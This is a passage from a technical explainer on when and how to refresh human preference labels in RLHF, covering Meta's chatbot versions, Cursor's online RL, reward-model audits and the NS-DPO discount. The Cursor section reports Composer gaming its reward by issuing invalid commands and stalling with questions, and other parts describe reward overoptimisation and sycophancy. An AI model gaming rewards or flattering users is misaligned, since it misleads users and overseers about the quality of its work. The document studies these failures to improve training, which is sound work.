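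Llama 3's schedule is therefore hard to compare with Wolf and colleagues' simulated experiment, in which most methods gained little after the third round. The experiment used the same type of instructions throughout, while Meta was deliberately changing the task. A fifth or sixth round can be worthwhile if it covers requests that earlier rounds left out, even when more labels on the old requests would add little.

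### CharacterFlywheel

Meta developed seven versions of its social chatbot model before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and deployed eight more between August 2024 and April 2025. Each version went through roughly the same cycle.

1. Sample recent conversations, remove unsafe or private material and near-duplicates, and limit any one chatbot character to 3% of the sample.
2. Ask annotators which of two responses is more engaging, and have them rewrite poor ones.
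3. Train the reward models on the old and new comparisons.
4. Generate several responses to recent prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as examples to imitate.
5. Train the policy on these examples, fix urgent problems with a small amount of DPO, and then use reinforcement learning.
6. Give the new version to a random group of users for a seven-day A/B test against the current one.

The tests measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the chatbots at all, and depth, the amount of engagement per active user. Seven of the eight public versions raised both. These results don't measure the value of new labels, though, because the versions differed in other ways. For example, letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% on its own.

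The A/B test of newer against older prompts, described earlier, came closer to isolating the effect of newer data. Nie and colleagues found that the newer prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. However, they refreshed the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not the preference labels.

A separate experiment suggests why old prompts might do harm. During reinforcement learning, the conversation so far is fixed and the policy writes only the next response, often copying the style of the chatbot's earlier turns. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. A policy that trains on old conversations may copy the style of an older version of the chatbot in the same way.

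### What V12 says about a monthly schedule

V12 lowered engagement depth, although the reward model strongly preferred it on users' prompts. Regular collection did not prevent this failure. Meta was releasing new versions and collecting labels about once a month at the time, so it seems a policy can overoptimise within a single cycle.

The CharacterFlywheel paper describes V12's conflicting win rates in two ways. The main text reports 70.7% on users' prompts and 43.7% on internal prompts, while a figure caption describes the results as coming from two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and one on users' conversations. Either way, the warning came from comparing results based on different data.

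Emoji use also jumped in V11 and V12, and Nie and colleagues changed the annotation guidelines and the data to reduce it. But V11 still raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone probably don't explain why V12 did badly.

The same problem appeared in a milder form before the launch. When annotators compared each version with the previous one, they preferred the new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The reward model's win rates for these versions were between 53.6% and 57.6%. These rates correctly showed that the versions were improving but overestimated by how much, so they were a poor substitute for human comparisons.

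A version that passes its A/B test may still not be better for its users. A conversation can run long because someone is enjoying it, because they are getting help, or because the chatbot hasn't given them a straight answer. Collecting labels more often would not reveal the reason if annotators are asked to choose the more engaging response. A developer would need other evidence, such as a later survey asking users whether the conversations had been worthwhile.

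### Feedback within hours

Some products now update much faster by learning from what users do. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, or 25 to 33 million requests at that volume.

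Nobody compares two suggestions in this system. The programmer accepts or ignores a single one, and the model gets a reward. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs fresh data because its reinforcement-learning method assumes that the current version of the model made the suggestions, and each update makes the previous data slightly out of date.

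The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If they had previously accepted 25 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. This is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but it came from leaving out bad suggestions rather than offering more good ones.

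In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn users' reactions into rewards, update the model, check it on a set of tests and release it as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

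Composer twice learned to exploit the reward even though its data were only hours old. It issues commands to read files or run programs, and the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

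Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than a simulated test does, because people who want their work done won't tolerate them. This is plausible for failures that users notice at once, but less convincing for an edit that works today and causes a fault next month, because the model will already have been rewarded. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours between replies from the user, which will make feedback rarer but let people judge a finished result. The useful interval then depends partly on how long people take to find out whether the work was good.

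Meta's experience with thumbs-up reactions also casts doubt on fast feedback. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict these reactions favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. Nie and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them, which OpenAI had identified as a problem in ChatGPT.

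The developers concluded that signals such as thumbs-up reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank example responses. Collecting these reactions every hour would have kept the data current, but it would also have taught the policy to flatter users sooner. Newer data helps with policy shift and preference drift, but it doesn't fix a signal that measures the wrong thing.

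### A calendar or a measurement

A fixed schedule has practical advantages. Annotators need steady work and training, and vendors deliver in batches, so a developer who orders labels only after finding a problem may wait weeks for them. Regular collection can also reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. But the policy does not change at a regular pace, so a monthly schedule may be far too slow during intensive training and needlessly frequent when the policy, the product and its users have barely changed.

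Developers can instead collect new labels when a measurement suggests that the old ones no longer work. The easiest measurement is the policy's distance from its starting point, which many RLHF systems already compute for the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Under that relation, doubling the gain in score takes four times the divergence, so the last few points can require a large increase in divergence.

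But distance does not show whether the policy has become better or worse, and no limit applies to every reward model, because the point at which one fails depends on its size and training data. A developer could record the distance at which the reward model's scores last stopped matching human judgements, and schedule a check before the next policy reaches it.

Measuring disagreement between reward models is more informative and still needs no new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors.

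Two models trained on halves of the same dataset can share a bias, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and will then agree while both are wrong. Llama 2's developers used a more independent check, a second reward model trained on a range of public datasets. They saw no divergence between the two models and suggested that their frequent updates might have prevented it. This result is hard to interpret without human judgements, though, because a model trained on other people's labels may also share the main model's bias towards long or confident answers.

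Developers can foresee some changes without measuring anything. Meta, for example, knew in advance when its chatbots would start to create images. It makes sense to order labels for a planned feature or new annotation rules before the release instead of waiting for the reward model to fail.

### An audit with 500 pairs

The most direct check is to test the reward model on a small batch of fresh human labels. Suppose a developer samples 500 recent prompts at random, generates two responses to each with the current policy, and has annotators label which response they prefer. If the reward model scores the preferred response higher in 300 of the 500 pairs, its accuracy is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points.

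A reward model's 60% accuracy on new pairs means little unless the developer also knows its accuracy on older pairs that it had not trained on. Llama 2's final helpfulness reward model scored only 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test data, and its developers still found it useful. Meta could have compared accuracy on new and older pairs for Llama 2, because it kept 1,000 examples from every batch for testing.

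If the reward model in the illustration had scored 67% on 1,000 such pairs, its accuracy would have fallen by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The fall is probably real but could be as small as 2 points or as large as 12. A true fall of 3 points would usually go undetected. Labelling 2,000 fresh pairs instead of 500 would narrow the margin only to 3.6 points, because the older accuracy is uncertain too.

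A real fall in accuracy may occur even when the labels are current, because the new responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues trained their last reward model on all three stages of their data, so its labels were not out of date, but it scored 74% on test pairs from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The policies had improved, and choosing between two good answers is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one.

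A reward model's measured accuracy can change with the mix of clear and close preferences in the test data. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, 67.5% where they called it better, 60.9% where they called it slightly better, and 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. If a batch contained 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of these four kinds of pairs, respectively, the model's accuracy would be about 70%. If the proportions were reversed, the same model's accuracy would be about 62%.

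The developer should therefore ask annotators how strong each preference is and compare the reward model's old and new accuracy at each level. If the model has become less accurate on clear-cut pairs, it needs new labels. If its accuracy has fallen only because more of the pairs are close calls, collecting many similar pairs would mostly add more close calls.

The same 500 labels can also show whether the reward model favours the new policy more than annotators do, if each pair contains one response from that policy and one from its predecessor. Llama 2's developers paired responses this way to compare versions while collecting training data. If the reward model prefers the new policy in 71% of pairs and annotators prefer it in 52%, the 19-point gap shows something that accuracy alone would not, which is that the reward model's mistakes favour the new policy, as one would expect from overoptimisation.

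Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If a developer tests the reward model every week and orders labels whenever its accuracy falls below the 95% margin, chance alone will trigger about one order a year. Repeating a failed audit before ordering takes another 500 labels, far fewer than a full batch. A reasonable compromise between collecting on a fixed schedule and collecting only in response to warning signs is to run small audits regularly, add one when the policy has moved unusually far or reward models begin to disagree, and buy a large batch only when the audit results justify it.

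## Combining old labels with new ones

After collecting new labels, a developer can keep training on the old ones at full weight, give them less weight than the new ones, or remove them. The right choice depends on why the old labels went out of date.

### Keep, discount or discard

If only the policy has changed, the old labels are still correct and should stay in the reward model's training data. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping the labels from every round worked best in a simulation where only the policy changed. Old pairs are less useful for training a policy directly with DPO, because they compare responses the policy no longer generates.

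If preferences drift gradually, last month's label is a better guide than last year's, but both carry some information. The developer can then give older labels less weight.

A known break, such as new annotation rules, is different because labellers made the old labels under another standard. Suppose the developer told labellers in March to put practical help before empathy. February's labels on that choice follow the old standard and should be removed. The change doesn't affect February's labels on the 10 AM appointment, so throwing out the whole month would be wasteful. The prompts and responses behind the removed labels remain usable, and the developer only has to buy new labels for them.

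Discarding old labels can make an estimate less accurate even when preferences have changed. Suppose a developer has 900 old labels and 300 new ones on one kind of pair, and 60% of people now prefer the shorter reply. An estimate from the new labels alone would typically be off by 2.8 percentage points. Pooling all 1,200 labels halves that random error but adds a bias equal to three quarters of the shift in preferences. In this example, pooling is better if preferences have moved by less than about 3 points. After a shift of 10 points, the pooled estimate would be off by about 7.5.

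### NS-DPO: a discount for age

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), by Son and colleagues, applies such a discount. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on the time t:

P(w preferred to l at time t) = σ(r(w, t) − r(l, t))

The aim is a policy that suits preferences now, at time T. The labels come from steps 1 to T − 1, and NS-DPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on its age:

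γ^(T−t−1) × [−log σ(h)]

The constant γ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

With weekly steps and a γ of 0.95, for example, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 weeks, and a label 52 weeks older than the newest counts 7% as much. If the same number of labels arrives each week, estimates from the weighted data have the same random error as estimates from (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), or 39, weeks of equally weighted labels. A longer record hardly raises that figure, because the oldest labels have almost no weight.

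Son and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the average reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for today's preferences. The error has two parts. A learning error comes from having too few labels, and grows as the discount gets steeper. A tracking error comes from labels that describe earlier preferences, and shrinks as the discount gets steeper. The proof assumes a known drift budget B, which caps how far the best policy's parameters move in total over the whole record, whether gradually or in one jump. With γ chosen to balance the two errors, the regret is at most of the order of

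d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. For a fixed budget, halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels. Standard results for preferences that never change need only four times as many. And if preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the budget grows with the record, so collecting for longer stops improving the guarantee. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it needs some labels from every time step, which rules out a developer who buys them in occasional bursts.

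### The tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues spread 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs over 100 time steps and trained Llama-2-7B on them. One reward model supplied the labels up to a switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and another supplied the rest. Across runs, the two reward models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the pairs. In every run, NS-DPO with γ at 0.95 ranked more than half of the test pairs the same way as the newer reward model. DPO did about as well when the reward models disagreed on no more than about 70% of the pairs. When they disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, DPO scored up to 20 points lower than NS-DPO.

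The weights account for much of this. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the pairs have new labels, but NS-DPO gives them about 65% of the total weight.

The NS-DPO experiments on gradual drift blended survey answers from the United States into answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil, using answers on which the two countries clearly differed. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 60%, while methods without a discount were around 55% accurate. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn each period's preferences itself, made little difference.

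A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which drops every label older than a fixed age. In a small synthetic test, a window of well-chosen length eventually matched NS-DPO but took more training steps, and its results depended more on the length chosen than NS-DPO's did on γ. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

These tests measure how well a policy ranks existing responses. Because the responses never changed, the experiments cover preference drift but not policy shift. A real refresh usually has to deal with both.

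### What the discount costs, and how to choose it

Discounting older labels always gives up some information, even when preferences have not drifted. Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm in that case, because it matched DPO on UltraFeedback with unchanging labels. If that run also used 10,000 pairs over 100 steps, the discount left NS-DPO with the equivalent of about 3,900 pairs. The equal results suggest that this was enough for the test, but a developer with fewer labels might notice the loss.

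The next table shows the trade-off for a developer who has collected ten labels a week for two years on one kind of pair and wants to know what share of people now prefer the shorter reply. If that share has not changed, only the random error matters. The last two columns assume that the share has risen by 12 percentage points a year.

| γ per week | Equivalent weeks of labels | Random error | Error from drift | Combined error |
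|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep everything) | 104 | 1.6 points | 11.9 points | 12.0 points |
| 0.98 | 77 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 5.3 |

Under this drift, 0.90 does best of the five values. With 100 labels a week, 0.80 would do best, because random error would matter less. Noise has the opposite effect. If 20% of the labels are random flips and the developer corrects for them, every random error grows by two thirds, which makes 0.95 better than 0.90. The right discount depends on the noise rate as well as the speed of drift.

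The theory's recommended value is γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where B is how far the best parameters move over T steps and d is their number of dimensions. In the synthetic test, the best parameters are known to move about 3.1 units in eight dimensions over 100 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.94. Nobody knows B or d for a large language model.

For sudden changes in a dataset about helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues used a different rule, 1 − log(100) / (100 − c), where c is the step at which preferences changed. With natural logarithms, labels from just before the change get less than 1% of full weight, so the rule nearly discards them. It also requires knowing when preferences changed, and a developer who knows that could drop the older labels instead.

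A back-test is more practical. The developer sets aside the latest month of labels, trains a model on the earlier labels for each of several values of γ, and picks the value whose model best predicts the held-out labels. New prompts and new kinds of responses can distort this comparison, so some of the test labels should be fresh judgements of old pairs.

### Forgetting preferences that people still hold

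Leaving old pairs out of training can also erase learned behaviour that the policy should keep. Researchers in continual learning, where a model trains on one dataset after another, call this forgetting. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second, without returning to the first. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model had moved towards the labelled winner relative to the original model, so 50% means no overall change.

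| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
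| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness erased about two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness, and the loss was largest on the pairs where the model had been most confident. In UltraFeedback, training on the second objective improved results on the first. The number of old pairs a developer needs to replay therefore depends on what the model learns from the new ones. The simplest safeguard is to test each new policy on held-out pairs from earlier rounds.

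Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second objective pushed directly against the first. The two gradients were almost at right angles in every run, which the researchers take as a sign of indirect drift rather than direct conflict. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because almost any two directions in a space of 84 million parameters are nearly at right angles.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, try to prevent forgetting with a small store of old pairs. After each task, they add a random 20% of its pairs to the store and remove the oldest if it is full. They train on stored and new pairs together, with a loss that eases off once the policy has learned a pair:

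(1 − σ(h))² × [−log σ(h)]

This loss is a poor match for noisy labels because it gives almost no weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labeled and nearly full weight to pairs that it ranks the other way. In the earlier batch of ten flipped labels at h = −3 and ninety correct labels at h = 3, the flipped labels supply more than two thirds of the gradient weight under DPO and would supply over 99% under this loss.

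An outdated label in the store has the same effect as a flipped label. If users have come to prefer blunt replies and the policy has followed them, training treats every stored label for a warm reply as something the policy has forgotten, and pulls the policy back toward warm replies. LifeAlign also shrinks the part of each new parameter update that overlaps with earlier updates. This limits accidental damage, but updates that reflect a real reversal of preference would also overlap with earlier ones, so the method would weaken them too.

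Preventing forgetting is therefore not enough. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes conflict between old and new preferences as the main problem when values evolve, and says someone has to decide which preferences to preserve, update or apply only in some contexts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists adapting to changing preferences without forgetting as an open problem for DPO.

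### One new label, two procedures

Filters and reweighting methods rate a label by how well it matches a model's existing predictions, but a refresh is most valuable when the new labels contradict those predictions. Suppose a reward model trained on year-old labels gives a 90% probability that people prefer the warm reply over the blunt one in the panicking speaker example, but tastes have changed and 60% now prefer the blunt one. The developer shows the pair to a new annotator, who picks the blunt reply.

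Under NS-DPO with weekly steps and a γ of 0.95, this new label gets full weight, about 14 times that of a year-old label for the warm reply. A noise-handling method that relies on the old reward model would instead treat it as probably flipped. As in the earlier case, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance of a flip at an assumed noise rate of 20%.

Here is what would happen to 100 such labels if nobody had made a mistake.

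| Treatment | Total weight for blunt | Total weight for warm | Share for blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Weight by the chance of being correct | 18.5 | 38.9 | 32% |
| Drop labels the old model contradicts | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Reverse labels the old model contradicts | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A filter could therefore make a majority for the blunt reply look like unanimous support for the warm one. If the method used the same reward model to estimate the noise rate, it would estimate that 62.5% of the new labels were flipped, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. An estimate that high, or a sudden jump in the share of labels a filter rejects, should make the developer suspect the filter.

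The conflict also arises when preferences are stable and only the policy has changed. Suppose the current policy answers with an hour-by-hour rehearsal plan. Suppose also that, in the ensemble Asghari and colleagues use, half the networks give the plan a 10% chance of beating the warm reply and half give it 90%. Their method would select this pair for labeling. A filter that drops close calls would then discard it, because the average prediction is 50%.

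### Separating two kinds of doubt

One solution is to measure separately how much the networks disagree with one another and how much they expect people to disagree. If p is one network's prediction and p̄ the average over all of them, then

p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the overall uncertainty about one annotator's choice. The average of p × (1 − p) is the part due to ambiguity, because people would disagree even if the networks estimated the preference probabilities exactly. The variance of p is the part that more labels could remove.

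| Predictions | Overall uncertainty | Ambiguity | Removable by more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the networks give 10%, half give 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Every network gives 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every network gives 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

A filter based on this split would keep the rehearsal plan, which belongs in the top row, but could drop a pair from the middle row. A few extra labels would test the classification. If nine out of ten annotators prefer the plan, the retrained networks should converge on a high figure. If the annotators split five to five, the pair really was ambiguous and the networks should converge on 50%.

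The split does not help with preference drift. All the networks learned from the same old labels, so they would all give the warm reply 90%, as in the bottom row, and nothing would suggest that the preference had changed. An ensemble can detect unfamiliar responses, but not familiar ones about which people have changed their minds.

### Relabelling a random sample

New judgements can expose that kind of error. The developer draws a random sample of pairs from the new batch and has other annotators judge them without seeing the first label. Suppose the sample contains 50 labels that contradict the old reward model, like the one for the blunt reply. If 60% of people now prefer the blunt reply and nobody makes mistakes, the second annotators should repeat about 30 of the 50 labels. If 90% still prefer the warm reply and 20% of labels are flipped, they should repeat only about 13. Random variation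 would rarely be large enough to hide that difference.

The relabeled sample should include labels that agree with the old model, because some of those are wrong and relabeling only the suspicious ones would miss them. Annotators who share a bias will also give the same labels, so someone has to read a few of the pairs to tell a change in preferences from a shared mistake.

### Estimating the noise again each round

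A noise rate measured in one round may not apply in the next. Annotators change, and as the policy improves, the two replies in each pair get closer in quality, so people make more mistakes. Suppose 75% of people prefer one kind of reply throughout, but the share of labels flipped by mistake rises from 10% in the first batch to 20% in the second. The observed preference falls from 70% to 65%. A developer who still corrects for 10% would estimate the second batch's true preference at 69% and might wrongly report a six-point drift. Giving old labels less weight would make this error worse by favouring the noisier batch.

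The developer therefore has to estimate the noise again each round, without using the old reward model as the standard. Control pairs like the 10 AM appointment can provide part of this estimate. If annotators get 2% of them wrong in one batch and 12% in the next, their care or their understanding of the task has changed, whether or not preferences have. The developer still needs the relabelled sample to estimate the noise in hard pairs.

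Together, these measures cover more cases than any one alone, but nobody seems to have tested the combination on real preference data.

### A model that learned every night

No published study appears to vary noise handling and the refresh interval together. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) comes closest, with small models and simulated users. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated store. Each night it trained on the attempts that a separate judge model accepted after reading the user's reaction. The training data were mostly examples to imitate, with some preference pairs from second attempts.

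The judge could be too lenient or too strict. One version wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models using it stopped completing purchases after learning from one to three failed attempts on the first night. A stricter version cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints counted as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

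With the stricter judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the models trained on true outcomes still scored about 62. Only 2–10% of the four models' lessons over that time were failed attempts, but they received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more for the models trained on true outcomes.

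The small number of lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because models with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Repetition may also have contributed. Each night's training replayed roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day a model would have seen the same lesson for about three weeks. Kongsilp proposes giving the models trained on true outcomes only two lessons a day, which would show whether a small supply of correct lessons is enough to cause the decline.

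In one variant with the lenient judge, the models trained only after collecting five new lessons, and each lesson counted once however many steps it took. Two of five models collapsed instead of three, but that difference is too small to interpret, and the variant changed both the timing of training and the weighting of lessons.

A proper test would vary both filtering and refresh frequency. Every run could use the same number of labels, refreshed in either two or eight rounds, with or without a filter. Each combination could be run once with stable preferences and once with a known drift halfway through. If filtering helps when preferences are stable but hurts after the drift, comparing the two schedules would show whether more frequent refreshes reduce the harm.
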